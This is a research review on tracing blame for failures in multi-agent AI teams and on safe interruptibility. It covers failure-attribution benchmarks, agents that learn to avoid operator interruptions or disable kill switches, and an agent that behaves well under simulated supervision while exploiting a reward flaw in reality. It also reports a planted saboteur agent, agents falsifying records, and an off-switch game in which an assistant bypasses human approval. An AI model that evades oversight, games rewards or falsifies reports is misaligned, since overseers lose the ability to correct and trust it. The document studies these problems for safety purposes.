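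A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the whole effect of an action between the agents' later actions and changes in their environment. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10. Overriding it would have given the treatment an 82 per cent chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6 per cent came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4 per cent from the patient's condition. The part due to the patient's condition is what would be lost if both had acted as they would have after an override, but the patient's state had not responded to it.

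Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the effect between the clinician and the AI. Adding the two agent-specific effects would not work, because in their experiments the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95 per cent. In this case, the AI's later responses accounted for 26.5 per cent of the whole effect. A clinician who had never worked with this AI could not be expected to predict those responses, so the researchers suggest that the clinician should get only the remaining 73.5 per cent of the blame.

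The method assigns no share of an effect to an agent that acts only through others, however closely they follow its instructions. This limitation matters for teams of language models. In another of their experiments, a language model acted as a planner and gave instructions to two agents that moved objects around a grid. When the experimenters forced one agent to pick up a different object, the planner gave a new instruction about where to deliver it. The method attributed all of the effect to the agent that carried the object and none to the planner, because the planner could not change the grid directly.

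### When the agents are still learning

The methods described so far treat each agent's policy as fixed. If the agents are still learning, the overseer has to choose a checkpoint at which to apply these methods, and the division of blame can change completely from one checkpoint to the next.

Suppose both agents in the matching game start with the convention of choosing 0. B begins to drift towards 1, and A follows more slowly:

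| Moment | How often A chooses 0 | How often B chooses 0 | Average loss | A's Shapley blame | B's Shapley blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First checkpoint | 100% | 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second checkpoint | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the blame falls on B at the first checkpoint, and most of it falls on A at the second, although A is only adapting to a change that B started. Each result is correct for the policies at that checkpoint, but neither accounts for how those policies came about. Adding up the blame over the whole run would count every loss but still blame A for the losses that occurred while it was adapting.

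A structural causal model could in principle also include training. Suppose B explored by choosing 1 during training, which taught A to choose 1, and B later went back to 0, so the agents now mismatch. Changing A's latest choice would have prevented the mismatch, and so would changing B's exploratory choice if A would then have kept to 0. By the information-state definition, each action is a cause by itself, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. The analysis now includes B's influence, but it gives no reason to hold one agent more responsible than the other. The developer who set B's exploration rate could also be blamed, but the model leaves the developer out unless somebody adds them as an agent.

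Working out what A would have learned is also difficult in practice. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to remove the effect of one experience from a learner's training. An analyst can replay the same later data to the altered learner, or let the altered learner act again and collect new data. The results can differ because a learner's experience affects what it does next and therefore what it sees. In one of Rege's examples, an experience appears harmful under one method and helpful under the other. Rege proves that replaying fixed logs can't in general determine what would have happened with new data, though it can in some simple cases where the learner affects future data only through known action probabilities.

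Rege considers a single learner. With two learners, A and B, changing A's training would also change what B learns, and therefore A's later experience. No multi-agent version of this analysis seems to exist yet.

Other recent methods trace a learned behaviour back to the training data, also for one learner at a time. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) connects a checkpoint to the records in the latest batch of experience, and *RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea over several rounds of training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested several standard methods on a case where the responsible training data was known, and the results suggest caution. Nautiyal trained a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another by rewarding some of its early answers that contained the second word. The methods identified the responsible data four to five times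 better than chance, but so did a ranking by the size of each update, which ignored the behaviour. Within the period when the model was being updated, no method did clearly better than chance. Results for individual answers changed between training runs, and even between two samples from the same checkpoint.

Retraining gave clearer evidence. In a closely matched earlier setup, Nautiyal removed the rewarded answers and trained the model again. The behaviour became 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of other answers made no difference.

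An overseer with a simulator and saved checkpoints could try something similar with a team by restarting training from before B's drift, keeping B's policy frozen, and seeing whether A still learned the bad policy. Because learning can be chaotic, this would take many runs. It would also measure B's influence only relative to a B that never changed, and a comparison with a well-trained B might give a different answer.

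Teams of language models with fixed weights avoid much of this difficulty. If one agent misleads another with a message, the message is in the second agent's context and so is part of its information state. The causal definitions can then account for that influence without a model of training, as long as the overseer has a record of what each agent read.

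## How well can failures be traced in teams of language-model agents?

The source of a failure in a team of language models can be hard to find, even with a log of what the team did. The log may run to more than a hundred steps, and the agent that gives the wrong final answer may only be repeating another agent's mistake. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether language models can find the source by reading such logs.

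### The Who&When task

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark. The task is to read the log of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

The benchmark has 184 labelled failure logs from 127 systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each question, produced 126 of the logs. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with jobs such as browsing the web and reading files.

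Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels. They divided the logs between them, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. They judged what a correction would have changed without doing reruns to test it.

Attributing a failure to the earliest error is simple, but it can be arbitrary. Suppose the agents in the matching game take turns, A chooses 0, and B sees this and chooses 1. Correcting either choice would have produced a match. If both choices count as mistakes, A gets the blame because A went first, even though B had more information.

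Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to trace failures: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until the model found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The best results in 2025 identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in 14.2 per cent. On the Magentic-One logs, no method found the step more than 8.77 per cent of the time.

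### The best results now

Accuracy has risen a lot since then, especially for finding the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method called EMFA. It starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces back to the earlier outputs that step relied on. It then follows the errors forwards to see which ones other agents corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

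The table gives accuracy in per cent, for investigators that don't know the right answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Language model reads the whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
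| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

AgenTracer is a small model trained by reinforcement learning for this task alone. CHIEF arranges the log into a graph of causes before looking for the error. EMFA leads CHIEF by only 3.5 percentage points on the Magentic-One logs, which is two logs out of 58. The comparison also leaves out some recent methods, such as the one in *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu reports better step-level accuracy than methods based on language models, with 79 per cent less computing time than the fastest of them.

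EMFA's figures come from tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Step-level accuracy was lower with three newer open-weight models, at 25 to 29 per cent on the Magentic-One logs and about 40 per cent on the others. The method's prompts and rules may happen to suit GPT-4o. Liao and colleagues did not report EMFA results with the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

An overseer shouldn't treat agent-level and step-level accuracy as interchangeable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a prediction can name the wrong step but the right agent, because the same agent may act many times in one run. The two scores therefore need not rise together. Knowing the right agent shows a developer whose instructions to inspect, but not which decision to fix. The predicted step can also be far from the right one. In tests with a small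 model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions on the Magentic-One logs missed by more than 30 steps.

### Is there one right answer?

Who&When counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the experts' agreed label, even if another expert might have defended it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark, MP-Bench, to measure how often this happens. It has 289 logs, again from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Three experts independently reviewed every step of every log, marked each step they thought contributed to the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours in total.

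All three experts marked only 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked 27.8 per cent, and only one expert marked the remaining 56.1 per cent. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of a good plan. One might expect the team to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in how strict the experts were, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. The result is still a reason to doubt that every failure has one correct label. The same doubt applies to AgenTracer's training data, about 2,500 failures that an automated process labelled with a single answer each.

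For each log, In and colleagues ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. They then ran a language model on the log three times, ranked the steps by how many runs had named them, and compared the two rankings. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the steps that all the experts marked carry most of the weight. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent logs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Running three different models once each worked better than running one model three times, and the best combinations scored 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs and 0.82 on the CaptainAgent logs.

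In and colleagues conclude that models looked weak on earlier benchmarks because the benchmarks assumed a single answer, not because the models lacked ability. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the new score gives some credit for a step that only one expert marked, and most of the models were newer than those in the original tests. Even the best combination's ranking was far from perfect on the longer logs. But the study makes a good case for giving overseers a ranked list of suspects instead of a single suspect.

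### How much a fuller record helps

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21 per cent of the benchmark's failures can't be traced reliably from outputs alone. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a programming system with a single agent, whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Their software intercepts every call to a language model, so the record contains each agent's full input as well as its output. They also supply the systems so that investigators can rerun them.

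They gave the same investigator, a language-model agent that can search the record, different amounts of information about the same failures:

| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

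Chen and colleagues report that step accuracy rose from 17 to 30 per cent, a relative improvement of 76 per cent. Because only the information changed, the comparison is good evidence that the missing inputs matter. These results assume that the investigator knows the right answer to the team's task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59 per cent for identifying the agent and 26 per cent for identifying the step.

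Early errors were especially hard to find. Chen and colleagues sorted Magentic-One's failures into thirds by when the decisive step occurred. The investigator found that step in 8 per cent of the earliest third and 52 per cent of the latest third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently from Who&When, as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking into account who was supposed to catch mistakes. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Who&When counts the invention as the decisive error if correcting it would have saved the run, whereas TraceElephant counts the failed check.

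*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from mid-2025 in which four agents were organising an event and one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it. Under Who&When's rule, o3 would be at fault, while under TraceElephant's it would be Sonnet if checking was part of its job, and even complete logs would not settle which rule to use.

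### Agents that judge one another

A single investigator has to take in the whole log at once, which is difficult with many agents. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agents that did the work find the fault. A separate language model first lists the components that could have failed, which may include equipment and people as well as agents. Each agent then reviews the session from its own context, writes a report on its own and the others' behaviour, and votes privately for the components it blames. In the full version, the agents also read one another's reports and question one another before voting.

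Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this on 121 CaptainAgent logs from Who&When and on two teams in which they had planted faults. One team simulated a rehabilitation clinic for children, and the other a trading firm with twelve agents. The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right components:

| Team and model | Single evaluator | Private reports and votes | Votes after reading all reports |
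|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 55% | 58% |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36% | 50% | 46% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% | 63% | 58% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 120B | 32% | 47% | 45% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 20B | 13% | 31% | 32% |
| Trading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 85% | 36% |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 83% | 34% |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40% | 67% | 54% |

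Private voting beat the single evaluator in all nine comparisons, significantly so in eight. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring, though. The vote count always selects as many components as were at fault, a number an overseer wouldn't normally know. The single evaluator had to return its own list, and one extra name made its answer wrong.

In the trading firm, sharing the reports lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points with two of the models. Most of the reports mentioned a harmless oddity in the firm's data, financial results dated in the future. After reading them, many agents still voted for the real culprit but also voted for the analyst who handled those results. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit. Letting the agents question one another recovered some of the loss with these two models, but in the clinic it lowered accuracy by a further 13 to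 16 points.

The method also uses much more text than a single evaluator. On the clinic and trading teams, private reports and votes used 5 to 23 times as much, and the full version used up to 111 times as much.

Subtle sabotage was hard to detect. One researcher agent was planted to undermine the case for an investment while appearing to argue for it, as its role required. The full version identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs. The method also depends on honest reports. An overseer can't assume reports are honest after the July 2026 incident, when agents tried to falsify their records.

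### What better logging can solve

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives three reasons an overseer may be unable to find the agent that caused an outcome. Records may be missing or scattered. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, which the framework calls diffuse causation.

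The framework treats the first two problems as solvable by better record-keeping. That seems right when records are missing, but too optimistic when complete records are hard to classify. On TraceElephant, a full record nearly doubled accuracy in identifying the faulty step, but the investigator still named the wrong step in 70 per cent of cases. Experts with complete logs also disagreed about which steps were at fault.

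Better logging can't solve diffuse causation, in which many choices together cause a failure though none is a mistake. Suppose hundreds of drivers each take the road that was quicker yesterday, and together they block it. A perfect record would show every choice, but no driver made a mistake, and sending one driver another way would not have cleared the road. By Who&When's definition, this failure has no decisive error. The benchmark's labels assume that every failure has one, so its accuracy figures don't measure how well such cases can be traced. The clinic tests did include failures with several causes, but each of those causes was a fault in itself.

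When causation is diffuse, the framework attributes the outcome to the participating agents as a group. It also recommends deciding in advance which people will answer for the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one agent to blame. The Shapley value could still divide the harm among the drivers, but an overseer couldn't work out what to change from hundreds of tiny shares.

For the cases that logging can help with, the framework and TraceElephant together suggest recording:

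- each agent's complete input at every step, including its instructions, the messages it could see and anything the system added
- its output, with the arguments and results of every tool call
- the team's membership, settings and design
- a lasting identifier for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of one model may behave differently
- changes to shared files and memory, with their origin
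- how each agent interpreted the messages it received

The framework also recommends that agents pass work to one another in forms with fixed fields. If the departure airport field in a travel request is empty, the booking agent can ask for it. With a free-text request, the agent might guess the airport, and if it guessed wrong, an investigator would have to work out where the wrong airport came from.

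### What changes when the agents learn together

The agents in all these benchmarks have fixed weights. Their behaviour can still change during a run through their context, their memory and the messages they receive, but a full record captures those changes. The results therefore apply fairly directly to most teams now in use. They probably overstate how well failures can be traced in teams whose agents update their weights together, because the investigator would face the same difficulties and the policies would also be changing.

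Even slower kinds of adaptation are mostly missing from the evidence. CaptainAgent revises its team repeatedly while working on a question, but Zhang and colleagues kept only each team's final version and the log of its run. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools or workflows, and argues that failure diagnosis should guide these revisions. At the current accuracy of diagnosis, many revisions would target the wrong step, and each one would change the conditions for the other agents.

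The speaker-listener game shows how a log of a single run can omit the cause of a failure. Suppose the message 1 used to mean red, but an update has led the speaker to use it for blue. The light is blue, the speaker sends 1, and the listener answers "red". An investigator who had to choose one decisive step would blame either the message or the answer, although each was correct under the code that agent was using. The cause was the speaker's update, which isn't in the log because it happened between rounds.

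A benchmark on agents that update together would therefore need further records:

- a checkpoint of every agent before and after each update, including any changes to its instructions or memory
- the version of the agent behind each action, so that an investigator can tell which policies met
- the experience and rewards behind each update, in order, with the learning rate and random seed
- the probability of each chosen action and the exploration settings, to help distinguish exploration from a lasting change
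- any change to the environment's rules or rewards, with its time
- a simulator and training process that investigators can restart from any checkpoint

The last item matters because, as Rege showed, replaying fixed logs can't in general reveal what a learner would have done with new data.

Checkpoints can also help to locate errors directly. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score an action a in a situation s by

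β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

where π is a model after reinforcement learning, π_ref is an earlier checkpoint and β is a positive constant. A low score means that training made the action less likely. They predict that the decisive error is the step with the lowest score. On the Magentic-One logs this was about as accurate as AgenTracer, with no training for the task. But the theory behind the score assumes that the trained policy is the best one for an environment with fixed rules. When other agents are learning, a low score might only mean that the action had stopped working with the partners the model met in training.

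The labels would also have to change, because finding the action that made a run fail is different from finding the update that made that action likely. Either search may turn up several good answers or none. Because learning can be chaotic, expert judgement would be a weak basis for labelling updates, and those labels would have to come from many retraining runs with an update removed or altered.

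## What do learning agents make of being interrupted?

An overseer who has traced a failure, or sees one coming, may want to stop an agent or take over its controls for a while. If the agent is learning at the time, the interruption becomes part of its experience, and it may learn to avoid interruptions or to provoke them. In a team, one agent may also learn from what happens when another is interrupted. Most guarantees against this assume a finite environment that every agent sees in full, and nearly all the experiments are simulations.

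### One agent and a stop button

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to favor going outside, but the robot treated the person's interventions as part of the task.

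Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts: a rule I for when to interrupt, a policy π_INT that the agent follows in the meantime, such as braking, and a probability θ that the agent obeys when the rule calls for an interruption. If π is the policy it would otherwise follow, its actual policy is

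θ I π_INT + (1 − θ I) π

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt it and any policy it is made to follow while interrupted, the probability θ that an interruption takes effect when the rule calls for one can rise to 1 in such a way that the agent's learned policy π still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task. In other words, the agent should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

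Q-learning has this property because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Each update uses the reward just received and the highest value available in the next state, whether the agent then takes that best action or the operator forces a different one. Interruptions affect how often each entry in the table changes, but not the value it moves towards.

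Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the agent takes next, so it learns the value of a policy that includes the interruptions. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor is 0.5 and the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step. It can also earn 1 per step by taking a route through a second state, where the operator sometimes forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the operator steps in at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the second state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action sampled from its uninterrupted policy when updating its values.

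Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always interrupted the agent in a certain state would prevent that, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to stay below 1 and rise slowly. One schedule that works sets the exploration rate at 1/log t and θ at 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps taken. After a million steps, θ is about 0.93, so the agent still ignores about one in 14 attempts to stop it. A designer can make it obey more often, but it will then explore more slowly in the states where interruptions happen, which is an awkward trade-off for an emergency stop.

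Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the agent's whole policy. They also show that whether a method ignores overrides depends on the quantity it optimises, not on whether it is off-policy, since an on-policy variant of Sarsa ignores them too. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that get the most reward, do take overrides into account.

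One of their experiments shows why an overseer might prefer an agent that ignores oversight. The agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and the reward had a flaw that it could exploit in both. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Agents trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. They earned more reward, but the Q-learning agents made the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Each method produced the same policy in all 100 of its runs.

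Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, drinking a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made many of its later actions random. The methods that taught agents to leave their off switch alone also taught them to drink the whisky, because the methods treated the random actions as another override to ignore.

### Two cars on a narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows how the problem changes with two learners. Adam and Bob each ride in a self-driving car on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in front. The cars get a reward for speed and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't do this when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never takes control.

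Suppose Bob's car gets a reward of 1 per step at full speed and 0.4 when Adam brakes, and Adam brakes half the time if there is enough space behind him. Keeping a safe distance then earns 0.7 on average. If driving too close reduces the reward by 0.2 but stops Adam from braking, it earns 0.8, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam can still brake, but he doesn't dare to with a car so close behind, even when it snows and he needs to.

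Giving each car a safely interruptible learning rule would not prevent this. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so its rule has no interruptions to ignore. Adam's braking affects Bob's car only through the traffic ahead and the car's own reward, as any other road condition would. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could exploit this effect by braking in a pattern that teaches Bob's car a dangerous habit.

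### A definition without optimality

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares what the agent learns with the best policy for the task. With several learners, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and their joint learning may never settle on an equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop optimality and ask only that interruptions leave the learning process itself unchanged. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions:

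- The agents keep exploring. For some sequence of θ that rises to 1, they still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
- The one-step update does not depend on interruptions. If Qₜ stands for all the agents' current tables, s for the state and a for the action whose value the agent is updating, then

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a)

The second condition covers what an agent learns from a given action in a given state, but not how often that action occurs, so interruptions can still influence which behaviour the team settles on. Suppose two joint action learners, which keep a value for each combination of choices, start the matching game with all values at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the operator makes both choose 0 for 20 rounds, the value of that combination rises to 0.88. Two rounds in which both choose 1 raise the value of that combination to only 0.19.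 Every update was correct, but the agents now favour the convention the operator imposed. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can bias agents towards one of several equilibria in this way.

### Which learners pass

Joint action learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use what El Mhamdi and colleagues call a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if it doesn't use θ and if the recorded experience doesn't depend on θ, given the state, the joint action and the current values. Q-learning is neutral and ordinary Sarsa is not. The proof relies on the fact that the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the joint action, both of which a joint action learner records. If B takes action 1, the learner's update is therefore the same whether B's own policy selected that action or the operator forced it.

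But a joint action learner also has to choose its own action, and the one Claus and Boutilier tested does so by counting its partner's past choices. If the operator forces B to choose 1 in 90 per cent of rounds, A will count mostly 1s, even if B would always choose 0 on its own. The interruptions don't change A's four values, but they lead A to choose 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that the definition would also have to cover such counts and anything else that influences an agent's choice.

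Independent learners, which record only their own actions, fail even with Q-learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with the matching game. In every round, the operator makes A choose 0 with probability θ and, independently, makes B choose 1 with probability θ. When the operator doesn't intervene, each agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the choice it values more. Suppose B currently values 1 more, and A chooses 0. A earns a reward only if B chooses 0, which requires three things:

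1. The operator leaves B alone, with probability 1 − θ.
2. B explores, with probability ε.
3. B's random pick is 0, with probability ½.

A's chance of a reward is therefore (ε/2)(1 − θ). If ε is 0.1, it is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 when θ is 0.9. The chance that A's value for 0 goes up after this round depends on θ, which breaks the second condition.

The effect is larger if B values 0 more. B then chooses 0 with probability 0.95 when it isn't interrupted but only 0.095 when θ is 0.9, so A's best choice switches from 0 to 1. If the interruptions go on long enough, A learns to choose 1 because the operator makes B choose 1, and B learns to choose 0 because the operator makes A choose 0. When the interruptions stop, the agents match in only about 10 per cent of rounds until they relearn the game.

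### Announcing every interruption

El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a signal that shows every agent, at the end of each step, whether the operator interrupted any of them. If so, all the agents leave that step out of their learning, though they still act during it. In the matching game, A then learns only from rounds in which B acted freely. If B values 1 more than 0, A's chance of a reward for choosing 0 in those rounds is 0.05, whatever θ is.

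This can waste a lot of data. With two agents and θ at 0.9, the operator leaves both alone in only 1 per cent of rounds. If the operator tried to interrupt ten agents equally often, only one round in ten billion would be usable. This is the worst case, and real operators would presumably intervene much less, but the loss grows quickly with the size of the team because interrupting any agent removes the round for all of them.

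An alternative is to disguise the interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that an agent loses reward if a kill switch ends its trial early, which gives it a reason to disable the switch. The paper proposes making the interrupted agent believe that it is still acting and earning reward. In a team, though, the other agents would also need a consistent illusion, or they would learn from how the interruption affected them.

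### When removing data misleads the agents

Removing interrupted steps works only if the decision to interrupt depends solely on the current state and the agents' actions. If it also depends on what happens next, the remaining data are biased. Suppose a manoeuvre earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and causes a crash with a reward of −20 the tenth time, so its average reward is −1.1. If an operator interrupts whenever a crash begins, and the agents discard those steps, the manoeuvre appears to earn 1 every time, so the agents would learn to prefer it.

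El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the general case in an appendix. If every interruption happens on the way into one state, removing the interruptions makes the agents learn that the state is unreachable. Orseau and Armstrong had already warned that removing interrupted histories would probably introduce a bias. The theorem avoids this bias by assuming that the operator decides before seeing the outcome, but people often intervene because they have seen something start to go wrong.

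An operator who decides in advance can cause the same bias by using information that the agents lack. If Adam brakes whenever he sees ice that the cars' sensors miss, the cars will learn only from dry roads. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every agent sees the full state.

Partial observability also allows an interruption to affect later steps that carry no interruption signal. In the two-agent tiger problem, suppose the operator makes one agent listen when it was about to open a door. Both agents discard that step. They keep the next step because nobody is interrupted. But the agent that was made to listen has heard an extra sound and may act differently because of it. Its partner then learns from behaviour that the interruption helped to cause.

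The signal also has to be very reliable. With two agents and θ at 0.9, interrupted rounds are so common that if the signal failed to announce 1 per cent of them, about half of the rounds the agents learn from would be ones they should have discarded. If different organisations run the agents, there may be no common signal.

The proofs also assume that the agents store their values in tables, where changing one entry does not affect the others. In a neural network, every update can change the values of many states. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave this case open and warn that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest a replay memory that favours steps from long after the last interruption.

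### Interruptions and memory

An agent with a partial view needs its history, so it can't simply forget an interruption. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after an override ends. In the simulation, a drone controlled by a network with a memory learned to reach a destination while avoiding ten other aircraft. A supervisor occasionally took over the steering for up to two seconds. During these overrides, the memory kept updating on the results of manoeuvres that the drone's own policy had not chosen.

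Conrad and colleagues compared pairs of drone flights that started identically, with an override in only one of each pair. With a standard network, in about 15 per cent of pairs the interrupted drone crashed and its twin didn't, not counting crashes during the override or just after it. These crashes happened partly because the override had altered the drone's memory. When they copied that memory into the twin without changing the twin's position, the twin's collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent. Wiping the memory at the end of an override made collisions more common, because it also removed useful information about traffic.

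Their solution keeps more of the interrupted data than El Mhamdi and colleagues' does. The drone receives a flag when a supervisor has replaced its action. Its policy gets no direct credit or blame for actions it proposed but didn't carry out, but the interrupted steps still train its memory and its estimates of future reward. The best of three designs reduced the later crashes by 74 per cent. In a small test with a human operator, the share of flights that failed only because of an interruption fell from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent.

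This does not show that the drone would leave its supervisor able to intervene. Its estimates of future reward include the effects of overrides, so an action can gain or lose credit because of an override that follows it. During training, the overrides came at random times, so the drone had no way to avoid them. If the supervisor had stepped in only when other aircraft came close, as in some of the later tests, training might also have taught the drone to avoid overrides by keeping away from other aircraft. The other aircraft did not learn, so the study doesn't address the two-car problem either.

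The term "safely interruptible" has also acquired a different meaning. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) train language models to work with a partner that makes suggestions. They call a model safely interruptible if it adopts helpful suggestions and resists misleading ones. In one puzzle, a good collaborator refuses to turn over an irrelevant card. This skill is useful in a colleague, but an overseer can't be sure of stopping an agent that judges each intervention on its merits.

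### An assistant with a reason not to wait

In the models of interruption so far, the operator's override takes effect whenever θ allows it, and the concern is what the agents learn from it. An agent might also be able to bypass the overseer. In the original off-switch game, from 2017, an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. The assistant and the person share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. If the person is rational, the assistant therefore loses nothing by waiting.

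Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the assistant does. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

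| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the person still approves only on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant then bypasses the person half the time, even though their interests are identical and the person is perfectly rational.

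In this arrangement, the person also learns something when the assistant waits, because it asks only when it has modern code. This helps explain why some obvious remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always wait without loss if the person already knows everything relevant that it has observed, or if it can report all its observations. If neither condition holds, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If the person sees the full number, the best assistant asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average rises to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it wait less often.

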